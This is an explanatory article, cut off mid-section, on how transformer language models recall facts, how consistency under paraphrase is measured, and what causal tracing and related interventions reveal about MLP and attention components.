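# Factual recall inside language models and why fine-tuning changes their consistency

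## What are factual recall and consistency, and how are they measured?

Large language models hold a great deal of information about the world in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Factual recall is the process by which a model retrieves a fact from its weights in response to a prompt. The answer can depend on the prompt's wording. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) gave the language model BERT the words "Adriaan Pauw was born in" followed by a blank. BERT filled the blank with Amsterdam, the correct birthplace of Pauw, a seventeenth-century Dutch statesman. When the sentence began "Adriaan Pauw is native to", BERT answered Madagascar.

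Newer models fail in the same way, though less often. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reword questions in ways that keep their meaning but still cause errors. They tested it on questions that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had answered correctly in their original form. After a single rewording, GPT-5 got between 4.5 and 10 percent of them wrong, depending on the dataset and the size of the rewriting model. With five rewordings per question, GPT-5 got at least one version wrong for 12 to 26 percent of the questions. Ordinary users probably see lower error rates, because the training rewarded wordings that cause mistakes, and another language model judged whether the rewordings kept the original meaning.

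Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. In "Paris is the capital of France", Paris is the subject, "is the capital of" is the relation and France is the object. A recall test gives the model the subject and relation, and the model has to produce the object. Consistency is how often the model produces the same object when the question is reworded without changing its meaning, whether or not that object is right.

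Recalling a fact from the weights differs from reading it in the prompt. If an earlier sentence in the prompt states that Pauw was born in Amsterdam, a model can complete "Pauw was born in" by copying. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-studied mechanism for this, the induction head. If B followed A earlier in the prompt and A has just appeared again, the induction head raises the probability of B, whatever A and B are. Because a model with no stored knowledge of Pauw could pass such a test, experiments on recall use prompts that leave the answer out.

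### The parts of a transformer that recall uses

Explaining why two wordings of a prompt get different answers requires looking at what happens inside the model between the prompt and the answer. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The networks here are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models.

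A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position after a given layer is the hidden state of that position. Each layer changes it by addition, which Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024), in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, write as

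h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + f(l)

where h(l) is the hidden state entering layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention and f(l) is the output of its MLP.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, takes the weighted sum of their hidden states, transforms it, and adds the result to the hidden state at the current position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on one position at a time. Its input is h(l) + a(l), which includes the information attention has just added. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common reading of the MLP as a memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns in the input vector and the second supplies a vector to add for each pattern detected.

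The two token positions that matter most in what follows are the last subject position and the last position. In "Adriaan Pauw was born in", these are the final token of "Pauw" and the token "in", from which the model predicts the answer. In a left-to-right model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden states at "Pauw" are identical in "Adriaan Pauw was born in" and "Adriaan Pauw is native to". If the model answers those two prompts differently, the difference must arise after the subject. This reasoning does not apply to BERT, an older kind of transformer that uses the text on both sides of a blank. Even in a left-to-right model, putting different words before the name can change the hidden states at the name.

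After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position by the output embedding matrix E, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers can do the same multiplication with the hidden state of a middle layer, or with a(l) or f(l) alone, to see which tokens score highest for that vector. This method is called vocabulary projection, or the logit lens.

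Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so the projected scores also add up, ignoring the rescaling step that transformers apply. In an invented example, the hidden state before a certain layer projects to a score of 1.0 for Amsterdam and 1.5 for Luxembourg. That layer's attention output projects to 2.0 for Amsterdam and 0.2 for Luxembourg, and its MLP output projects to zero for both. After the layer, Amsterdam leads by 3.0 to 1.7, so we can say that attention at this layer put it ahead.

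The method has limits. *PatchLens* (2026), an account of interpretability tools for non-experts, notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model later uses may never appear as a top-ranked token. Ferrando and colleagues add that in some models, projecting the middle layers yields nothing plausible. Other researchers have responded by training a small correction for each layer, which they apply before projecting. Barez and colleagues raise a more general worry about earlier studies that trained classifiers to read features such as sentence length from a network's internal vectors. They argue that it is unclear what one may conclude from finding information inside a network. Projection alone cannot show whether the model uses the information it reveals. To test this, researchers alter internal vectors and observe the effect on the answer,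 as in causal tracing, which the next section covers.

### Base models and instruction tuning

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token over a very large body of text, so it continues whatever document it is given. Given "Where was Adriaan Pauw born?", it may answer or it may add a second quiz question, since both are plausible continuations. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific set of data. Instruction tuning is a form of fine-tuning that trains a base model on instructions paired with good responses, so that it learns to answer questions.

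Fierro and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning could make a model less sensitive to wording, because instruction datasets contain many phrasings of the same kind of request, all with the same target behaviour. Most of the ten tuned models they tested were more consistent than their base model on factual prompts, but a few were not. Base models do best with a sentence to complete and tuned models with an instruction to follow, so Fierro and colleagues gave the two kinds different prompts. Their comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the tuning and the prompt style that suits it.

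### Measuring consistency with ParaRel

The standard test is ParaRel, by Elazar and colleagues. They started from an earlier benchmark, LAMA, which checks a model's knowledge with one sentence pattern per relation, such as "[X] was born in [Y]". They then added patterns with the same meaning, taken from an existing automatic collection, Wikipedia sentences and their own annotators. ParaRel has 328 patterns for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 patterns per relation and an average of 8.63. Graduate students compared a sample of the new patterns with the originals and accepted 95.5 percent as paraphrases.

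Elazar and colleagues measured consistency only on the 31 relations in which each subject has a single right object. Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model that names Albania under one wording and Bulgaria under another has made no mistake. They also limited the model's choices to objects that occur in the data for that relation. For a birthplace, BERT has to pick from a list of places, even if an ordinary noun would also fit the blank. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), which tests later models on an improved version of ParaRel, keeps both restrictions.

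Consistency is the share of answer pairs that match. A relation with n wordings gives n(n−1)/2 pairs of answers for each subject. Suppose a model answers Amsterdam to four of five wordings and Luxembourg to the fifth. The five answers make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. The four Amsterdam answers make 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 matching pairs, and the Luxembourg answer matches none of the others, so consistency is 6/10, or 0.6.

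Pairwise consistency is the chance that two wordings picked at random get the same answer. If one answer differs among n otherwise identical ones, the score drops from 1 by 2/n, to 0 with two wordings, 0.6 with five, and 0.9 with twenty. A single answer can therefore change the score a lot for relations with few wordings, and the overall ParaRel figure, an average over relations, gives them as much weight as the rest. Counting how many answers go with the majority would give 0.8 instead of 0.6 in the five-wording case, so the two measures should not be mixed when comparing studies.

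Elazar and colleagues ran the test on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which were leading models in 2018 and 2019. Their figures, in percent, include a baseline that always answers with the most common object for the relation:

| Model | Accuracy on the original pattern | Consistency | Correct under every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common object | 23.1 | 100.0 | 23.1 |
| BERT-base | 45.8 | 58.5 | 27.0 |
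| BERT-large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7 | 52.1 | 23.8 |

Even the best model, BERT-large, gave conflicting answers to nearly four in ten pairs of patterns, despite choosing from a restricted list. Its consistency varied widely between relations, with 92 percent on capital-of and 44 percent on owned-by. When two patterns had the same syntax and word choice and differed only in things like tense or word order, its consistency was still only 78.7 percent. It was more consistent on facts where at least one pattern produced the right object (65.2 percent) than on facts where none did (48.1 percent).

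These numbers are now out of date. LLaMA-7b, the base model that Fierro and colleagues studied, scored 81.9 on ParaRel, though under different test conditions. One negative result from the older study is still relevant to what causes inconsistency. Elazar and colleagues found that the last-layer representations of the blank grouped mainly by sentence pattern and hardly at all by subject. For all models except one, the strength of this grouping had almost no correlation with the model's consistency, so it does not seem to explain inconsistency in those models. Elazar and colleagues left the causes to future work.

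### Consistent and wrong, accurate and inconsistent

A consistency score doesn't measure whether a model's answers are true. BERT-large named Microsoft as the developer of Yahoo! Messenger under all three wordings that Elazar and colleagues print, even though the product's name contains the right answer. The most-common-object baseline in the table is perfectly consistent but gives the wrong answer three times out of four.

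Training can make a model more consistent but less accurate. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base further with its usual word-prediction objective plus a penalty for giving different answer probabilities to different wordings. On relations absent from this training, consistency rose from 58.2 to 64.0 percent and accuracy from 45.6 to 47.4 percent. When they kept only the penalty, consistency rose to 80.8 percent but accuracy fell to 16.9 percent. Claims that fine-tuning improved consistency should therefore also report accuracy, or use a measure that combines the two. The last column of the table is one such measure, and *UniArk* (2024) uses another, which counts agreement only among correct predictions.

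Two models can be equally accurate but differ in consistency. Suppose each is asked about ten facts, in five wordings per fact. Model A gets six facts right under every wording and gives one fixed wrong answer for each of the other four. Model B gets every fact right under three wordings and gives two different wrong answers under the other two. Its errors are spread evenly across the wordings, so both models score 60 percent on every wording. Model A has a consistency of 1.0 because its answer for each fact never changes. Model B has a consistency of 0.3 because its answers match for only 3 of the 10 pairs of wordings for each fact.

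Real models show milder versions of this. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems, using the original wording and several paraphrases of each question. One of the smaller models, Qwen-3 1.7B, scored 16.9 percent on the factual set TruthfulQA both with the original wording and by majority vote over all wordings. Yet the two methods gave different grades on 23 percent of the questions, with gains and losses of correct answers cancelling out. Answers were graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some of these differences may be switches between a wrong answer and a refusal, while two different wrong answers count as no change. The 23 percent figure is therefore related to pairwise consistency but cannot be converted into it.

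Faghih and colleagues also separate the share of questions a model gets right under at least one wording from the share it gets right under all of them. Single-prompt accuracy falls in between. The same was true in older data for BERT-large, which found the right object with at least one pattern for 65.7 percent of facts, with the original pattern for 48.1 percent, and with every pattern for 29.5 percent. The at-least-one share may overstate what a model knows, because it counts lucky guesses and more wordings give more chances to guess. Faghih and colleagues lean toward treating this share as the model's knowledge and attributing the lower figures to poor retrieval.

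### Accuracy spread

Accuracy spread is the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy over a set of equivalent prompts. If a model scores 62 percent with one instruction, 58 with a second and 65 with a third, its spread is 65 − 58 = 7 points. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* and applied it to prompt layout: separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. Across 53 tasks and several models, they found a median spread of 7.5 points from ten randomly chosen formats, and an extreme case of 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B.

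Spread is easy to compute because it needs only the totals, but those totals don't show how many individual answers changed. A spread of 7 points guarantees that at least 7 percent of the questions went from right under the best prompt to wrong under the worst, but it doesn't limit how many others changed. Models A and B above, for example, both have a spread of zero. Adding prompts can widen the spread but never narrow it, so a spread over three prompts and a spread over ten are different quantities.

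Fierro and colleagues measured spread on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, using three phrasings of the instruction. MMLU prompts include the right answer among the options, and many of the questions require reasoning, so a change in spread on MMLU is weaker evidence about recall from the weights than a change on ParaRel.

### Which rewordings these measures cover

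ParaRel mostly tests small changes within a single sentence. Elazar and colleagues classified 100 of its paraphrase pairs, allowing more than one label per pair. Forty-one involved a synonym ("died in", "expired at"), 16 a change of function words, 11 an irrelevant addition, 10 a change of tense and 7 a switch between active and passive. Some pairs are only loosely equivalent, and Elazar and colleagues call them quasi-paraphrases. For example, a model might complete "native to" with a country and "born in" with that country's capital. The two answers are compatible, but they count as inconsistent because they name different objects. Such pairs may account for part of the measured inconsistency.

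The patterns are also statements with a blank, whereas people mostly ask questions. Faghih and colleagues used free-form questions, which are closer to ordinary use. They discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original and kept only those that passed two automatic checks for equal meaning. Human annotators agreed with the checks in 92 to 98 percent of cases. A left-to-right model can only fill a blank at the end of the text, so patterns that put the object first, such as "[Y] owns [X]", can't be used unless they are rephrased as questions.

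ParaRel's patterns are all in English, so it does not test consistency under translation. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) reports that two multilingual models were nearly as consistent as BERT in English but considerably less consistent in other languages. ParaRel also uses the same string for the subject [X] in every pattern for a fact, so the score does not measure whether the model's answer changes when a user writes "Holland" for "the Netherlands" or describes a person without naming them. This is a sizeable gap for a study of recall, because a different name changes the tokens at the positions where information about the subject accumulates.

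## Where in a transformer is a fact recalled?

### MLP layers as key-value memories

In a standard transformer, about two-thirds of each layer's parameters belong to the MLP and the rest to attention, so the MLP layers are an obvious place to look for stored facts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave this idea a precise form. Leaving out constant terms, they write an MLP layer as

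MLP(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the input vector at one token position, and K and V are the layer's two weight matrices. Each row of K is a key, and the matching row of V is that key's value. The layer takes the dot product of x with every key. The function f, which in their model turns negative numbers into zero, converts each product into a coefficient. The output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its coefficient.

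Suppose a layer has three keys, and their dot products with the input x are 2, 0.5 and −1. The coefficients are 2, 0.5 and 0, so the output is 2v₁ + 0.5v₂. The third value adds nothing because the input did not match its key. Such a layer could store the location of the Space Needle if one key matched inputs about it and that key's value raised the score of "Seattle".

Geva and colleagues studied what real keys match by sampling ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, which had 4,096 keys per layer. For each key, they retrieved the 25 training passages that produced the highest coefficients, and graduate students looked for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. A key in layer 1 matched text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in layer 16 matched text about television shows. Most patterns in layers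 1 to 9 concerned surface wording, but from layer 10 upwards more of them concerned meaning.

The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues projected each value onto the vocabulary and compared its top token with the word that followed the passage best matching its key. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never agreed. In the upper layers, agreement rose to about 3.5 percent, which is still low but far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance. They suggest that the lower layers may represent information in a different vector space, which the output embedding matrix cannot decode. This is a serious gap for the study of facts, because the experiments described below place much of factual recall in early and middle layers.

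A single key-value pair also rarely determines what a layer adds. For a typical input, between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 pairs had a coefficient above zero. In at least 68 percent of examples, the top token for the layer's whole output differed from the top token of every individual value. So if MLP layers store facts, they probably don't store each one in a single pair.

Geva and colleagues studied next-word prediction in general and did not alter any keys or values, so their results do not establish that MLP layers store facts. Researchers still use the key-value interpretation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same formula, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes earlier studies as strong evidence that MLPs are a place where language models store facts.

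### Causal tracing step by step

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs, copy an internal vector from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version for facts called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

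1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researchers save the hidden state at every token position and layer, along with the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but overwrite one hidden state, at one position and layer, with the state saved from the clean run. The model then computes everything after that point as usual.

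If restoring the state brings back much of the lost probability, the state matters for the answer. Meng and colleagues measure this with the indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(answer, corrupted with one state restored) − P(answer, corrupted)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of "Seattle" is 0.60 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run, and 0.55 after the restoration. The total effect is the clean probability minus the corrupted one, or 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. The indirect effect is the restored probability minus the corrupted one, or 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45. Restoring this one state therefore recovered nine-tenths of the probability that the noise had removed. Repeating the restoration for every position and layer shows which states matter.

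Some high values on this map are unavoidable. The model computes its answer from the state at the last position after the last layer, so restoring that state always recovers the full clean probability. The informative results come from places where the network's design does not guarantee a large effect.

The noise also has to be strong enough. Meng and colleagues gave it a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. When the two standard deviations were equal, the answer's probability hardly fell, which left little to restore. Also adding noise to the token after the subject did not change the overall map.

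### Results for GPT-2 XL and similar models

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completed correctly. The correct object's average probability was 27.0 percent in the clean runs and 8.5 percent in the corrupted runs, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Restoring a state had a large effect at the last position in the late layers, as expected, and also at the last subject position in the early and middle layers. The average effect at the last subject position peaked at layer 15. Meng and colleagues report this peak as 8.7 points in their main text, but their appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0 percent, which works out to about 6.5 points. The discrepancy doesn't change the location of the peak, since both figures are for layer 15.

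Because a hidden state combines contributions from attention and MLPs, Meng and colleagues also restored the two kinds of output separately. Restoring the output of a single MLP layer did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject position, the best group of MLP outputs had an average effect of 6.6 points, and the best group of attention outputs only 1.6. Attention was more important at the last position of the prompt, where restoring a group of attention outputs centred on layer 32 raised the probability of the right answer to 16.5 percent, an effect of about 8 points.

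The 6.6 points are the best-known evidence that middle MLP layers recall facts. They are about a third of the total effect. Because they come from ten layers together, they don't show that a fact is located in any one layer.

Meng and colleagues also tested whether recall depends on the MLPs at the last subject position. They restored a hidden state there as before, but held the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values, which is called severing the MLPs. Restoring a state from the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring one from higher layers worked about as well as before. The low-layer states therefore help only if the MLPs can then process them, and most of that processing is finished before the higher layers. Severing attention did not produce this pattern. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and add its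 properties, which attention in higher layers then copies to the last position.

Meng and colleagues found similar maps in two smaller GPT-2 models, in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and in GPT-NeoX (20 billion). But in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first few layers at the last subject position had a more visible effect than in GPT-2 XL. They took this as a hint that attention weights may play a larger part in storing facts in these two models.

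Some facts do not follow the average pattern. When the model recalled who made Windows Media Player, the decisive states were at "Windows", not at the end of the name. Its recall of where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters did not depend on "Electric", and its recall of where Madame de Montesson died seemed to depend mainly on "Madame". In such cases the last subject position is a poor place to look for the fact, and the model may be relying on only part of the name.

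Hiding a subject with noise is crude because it can produce internal states that never occur with ordinary text. In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) swapped words instead. They asked two LLaMA-based models which of two compounds belonged to a drug group, then corrupted the prompt by replacing the group with one for which the other compound was correct. Restoring states in the first ten layers again had a strong effect, but it was largest in the middle of the group's name, not at its last token.

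This may have more to do with the prompts than with how the models store pharmacology. In the example that Khwaja and colleagues print, the names of the two groups, "vasoconstrictor agents" and "bronchoconstrictor agents", end in the same word, so in the lowest layers there is almost no difference to restore at the last token. The prompts also list the right answer among the options, so the model has to match a compound to a group but not produce the group's name.

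*Too Late to Recall* (2025) supports the same general picture, using attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching. In all the language models tested, early layers mattered at the subject's tokens, and middle-to-late layers mattered at the last position. In both regions, however, attention mattered as well as MLPs. Models given extra training to answer questions about images showed only the later region, which suggests that they did not use the early one when the subject came from a picture.

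### Seventeen models compared

All the models that Meng and colleagues traced belong to the GPT family or closely resemble it. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the work on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, ranging from 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The DeepSeek models are distilled, meaning that DeepSeek trained existing Qwen and LLaMA models further on text generated by its larger R1 model. For each model, Choe and colleagues used 100 factual prompts that it completed correctly.

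Their first experiment restored attention and MLP outputs, as Meng and colleagues had done. At the last subject position, early MLP layers had the largest effect in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, while early attention layers stood out in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model distilled into it. The contrast was less sharp across the full set of models, because both attention and MLPs contributed across the Qwen family, and early attention also had a noticeable effect in GPT-2 Large.

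The severing experiment gave a different result for Qwen. For each model, Choe and colleagues chose the layers where the restoration effect was most concentrated. They then held the attention or MLP outputs of those layers at their corrupted values and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared:

| Model | Effect lost when attention is severed | Effect lost when MLPs are severed |
|---|---|---|
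| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, Qwen depends on its MLPs about as much as LLaMA does, and hardly at all on attention. Choe and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the severing method, which on their account underestimates attention. When they block attention in one layer, the information can still arrive by another route, such as attention in a different layer. An MLP works on each position separately, so blocking it does more direct damage.

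The two results may also be compatible. A clean attention output comes from a run with the real subject, so copying it into the corrupted run restores information about which subject it was, whether or not attention stores anything else about it. In the severing test, the restored hidden state already contains this information, so attention at that position has little left to add, while the MLPs still have to turn the subject's identity into facts about it. If this is right, early attention in Qwen supplies the subject's identity, and MLPs look up its properties.

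Choe and colleagues then used a harsher intervention called a knockout, setting the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject position to zero in five consecutive layers. They measured its effect on the objects rate, which is the share of the model's 50 highest-ranked tokens for the subject that are close in meaning to words in Wikipedia passages about it. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, knocking out early MLP layers lowered this rate substantially. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and its DeepSeek counterpart, knocking out early attention also caused a substantial drop. Choe and colleagues conclude that these two models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

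The knockouts show that early attention matters in Qwen, but they don't establish where the facts are. A knockout differs from severing in that it uses zeros instead of corrupted values, covers a run of five layers, and measures something different. Any of these differences could explain the new result. The objects rate measures how many words related to the subject survive, not whether the model can still produce the right object. For the Space Needle, "tower" might count as much as "Seattle".

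Zeroing attention also stops information from moving between the tokens of a name. Without early attention, the state at "Needle" contains no information about "Space", so an MLP could fail to retrieve the fact even if its weights stored it. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 XL also has to combine the parts of a name. When Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration test with 100 single-token subjects, early attention still had a larger effect in the Qwen models than in the GPT family. The difference between families therefore seems real, but it is unclear what it means.

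The knockouts also produced exceptions within families, so it is only roughly correct to say that GPT and LLaMA use MLPs and Qwen uses attention. LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention, unlike LLaMA-3.1-8B. DeepSeek's 14B Qwen model depended on both attention and MLPs, and its 7B model gave inconsistent results.

Choe and colleagues found no single design feature that explains the pattern. The number of attention heads does not predict it, since Qwen-2.5-14B has 1,920 in total, more than GPT-2 XL's 1,200, but behaves like Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which has 336. MLP size, attention type and vocabulary size also do not separate the two groups. The cause could still be a combination of these features or a difference in training.

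Apart from the inconsistent case, the distilled models generally recalled facts through the same components as the models they came from. The one made from LLaMA relied mainly on early MLPs, while those made from Qwen also relied on early attention. Distillation of this kind is a form of fine-tuning, so the result suggests that a model can go through substantial further training without recall moving to different components.

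### Carrying, computing and storing a fact

Much of the disagreement about where a fact is recalled comes from treating three claims as one. The first is that a hidden state carries the fact, meaning that later layers can get the answer from it. The second is that a component computes the fact, meaning that the model needs that component to produce such a state. The third is that the component's weights store the fact, meaning that the link between the subject and the object is only in those weights.

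Restoring a hidden state tests only whether it carries the information later layers need. For example, if researchers restored all the embeddings of "The Space Needle" in the corrupted run, the model would answer exactly as in the clean run. The indirect effect would equal the total effect, even though the embeddings may contain no information about Seattle. They identify the subject, and the rest of the network recalls the fact. Similarly, a state in layer 15 may contain the answer, or only a better description of the subject that later layers use to find the answer.

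To test whether a component computes the fact, researchers have to interfere with that component, as severing and knockouts do. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, went further and searched for a smallest set of layers that a fact needs. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

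They first froze the subject by taking the hidden states at "Angela Merkel" after a given layer and feeding them unchanged to all later layers. If the model still answered "German", the subject needed no more processing after that layer. The earliest such layer was, on average, 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

Next they tested which layers up to that point were necessary. They passed Merkel's representation through a few layers and filled the others with states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still output "German" rather than "English", the layers filled with Gates's states were unnecessary. They chose the layers for Merkel one at a time, each time skipping as many as they could.

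Most facts needed several layers. A path had 5.9 steps on average in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the initial embedding as a step. In Qwen, 79 percent of the paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 33 percent in LLaMA. The rest of LLaMA's paths ran through all the early layers. When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into deeper layers, they found another working path for about 80 percent of the facts in LLaMA and 83 percent in Qwen.

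They also tested the state at the end of the shorter path. Replacing it with the state for another subject eliminated the right answer more than 99 percent of the time, so the answer depends on this state. But when they kept it and replaced the states in all the earlier layers with the other subject's, LLaMA answered correctly in only about 56 percent of cases, and Qwen in 44 percent. In the remaining cases, later tokens also relied on information from the subject's earlier layers, so a single state often doesn't carry the fact by itself.

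Hochman and colleagues conclude that the common picture of facts sitting in particular MLP layers is misleading. Their results are good evidence against the idea that a single layer recalls a fact on its own. They are weaker evidence about the separate roles of MLPs and attention, because the method keeps or skips whole layers. The alternative paths need particular caution because the search finds layers that can produce the answer under intervention, and Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model ever uses the deeper ones in a normal run.

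A layer can be necessary for recalling a fact without storing any of it. Hochman and colleagues point out that the layer may retrieve part of the fact from its weights, prepare the subject's representation for retrieval elsewhere, or convert a retrieved fact into a usable form. To show that weights store a fact, researchers have to change the weights.

In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), researchers built an MLP that contained a known set of artificial facts, froze it inside a one-layer transformer, and trained the transformer to answer questions about those facts. They then replaced the MLP with one containing different facts. If the transformer had memorised the original facts in its attention weights, it would have kept giving the old answers. With a large enough MLP, it gave the new answers with 99 percent accuracy. The researchers had to simplify the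 transformer to get this result, for example by removing the connections that add each component's output to the hidden state. The experiment shows that an MLP can serve as a replaceable store of facts, but not whether ordinary language models organise their knowledge this way.

Meng and colleagues changed the weights of one MLP layer in GPT-2 XL to insert a single false fact, and the model then gave the false answer even when the prompt was reworded. This shows that the layer's weights can control the answer. It is weaker evidence that the layer stored the original fact, since a new fact can be written into a layer that did not hold the old one. Edits also often work best in layers other than those that tracing identifies. Hochman and colleagues' explanation is that recall requires several steps, so an edit at any necessary step can change the answer, wherever the fact is stored.

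There is good evidence that early MLP layers in GPT models help compute facts about the subject, and some evidence that they store those facts. In Qwen, the experiments support the claim that early attention helps compute the subject's representation, but they don't show that it stores facts.

### How the components change during pretraining

The experiments described so far examined finished models. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tracked the components of recall while a model was learning. They used OLMo-7B, an open model with many published intermediate versions, and analysed 40 snapshots from 20 billion to 838 billion tokens of training, plus the final model, trained on about 2.7 trillion. They tested 160 facts from ten relations, such as a country's capital and a company's chief executive.

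The model took 25,000 training steps to reach 80 percent accuracy on facts whose answer is a place, language, sport or similar category, and 70,000 steps to reach it on facts whose answer is a person's name. By then, the right name was usually among the model's ten most likely answers, so the remaining difficulty was ranking it first.

For each snapshot, Hakimi and colleagues traced the prediction of each token back through the network and kept the components whose contribution passed a threshold. They sorted these components by role. General components contributed to tokens throughout the sentence, and entity components mainly to the subject and answer. Relation-answer components contributed to the answers for a particular relation, and fact-answer components only to the answer for a particular fact.

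The number of active attention heads rose from 113 of 1,024 in the first snapshot to 423 in the final model. General heads increased from 94 to 233 and fact-answer heads from 11 to 99. The model thus began with general-purpose heads and later added more specialised ones. Individual heads also switched roles often, especially in the early and late layers.

Fact-answer heads had the highest turnover. Of the heads that had this role in either the last of the 40 snapshots or the final model, only about 20 percent had it in both. This low overlap is less striking given that the last snapshot comes less than a third of the way through training, with another 1.9 trillion tokens to go.

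The 32 MLP layers appeared steadier. All contributed throughout training, and most kept a general role. Many took on relation-answer roles at around 35,000 to 40,000 steps, when accuracy passed 80 percent, but specialised layers usually returned to a general role later.

Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that part of this contrast may come from how they counted. They treated each MLP layer as one unit, though it contains thousands of neurons, so different neurons could take over a fact without changing the layer's label. They also set the threshold at 0.9 for MLP layers and 0.1 for attention heads. Causal tracing of all the snapshots would have taken too much computing power, so the roles reflect estimated contributions rather than the effects of interventions.

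If attention is the more changeable part of recall, fine-tuning might alter how a model retrieves facts more easily than it alters the facts in the MLPs. Hakimi and colleagues did not fine-tune OLMo-7B, and they list the effect of stable MLP layers on fine-tuning as an open question.

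## How does the model get from a subject and a relation to an answer?

The most influential step-by-step description of recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. Causal tracing had already pointed to the last subject position and the last position of the prompt. This account describes what happens at each of them and what passes between them. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple", the steps are:

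1. Subject enrichment. In the early layers, the hidden state at "Music" gains information about Beats Music, such as its links to audio, technology and Apple.
2. Relation propagation. Attention carries information from "is owned" to the last position, "by".
3. Attribute extraction. In later layers, attention from "by" to "Music" brings over the attribute that the relation asks for.

Geva and colleagues tested this account on GPT-2 XL and on the 28-layer GPT-J. They used about 1,200 prompts per model and kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. The account therefore describes successful recall, not which step goes wrong when a model gives a false answer.

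### Step 1: the subject's hidden state gains attributes

Geva and colleagues projected the hidden state at the last subject position onto the vocabulary to see what it contained. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the state for Iron Man gave high scores to "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

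To measure this across many subjects, they built a set of associated tokens for each one. They searched Wikipedia for passages containing the subject's name, split the passages into tokens, and removed common words and very short tokens. The attributes rate is the share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens that belong to this set:

attributes rate = (number of the top 50 tokens that are in the subject's set) / 50

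If 15 of the 50 tokens projected from the state at "Music" are in the set for Beats Music, the attributes rate is 15/50, or 30 percent.

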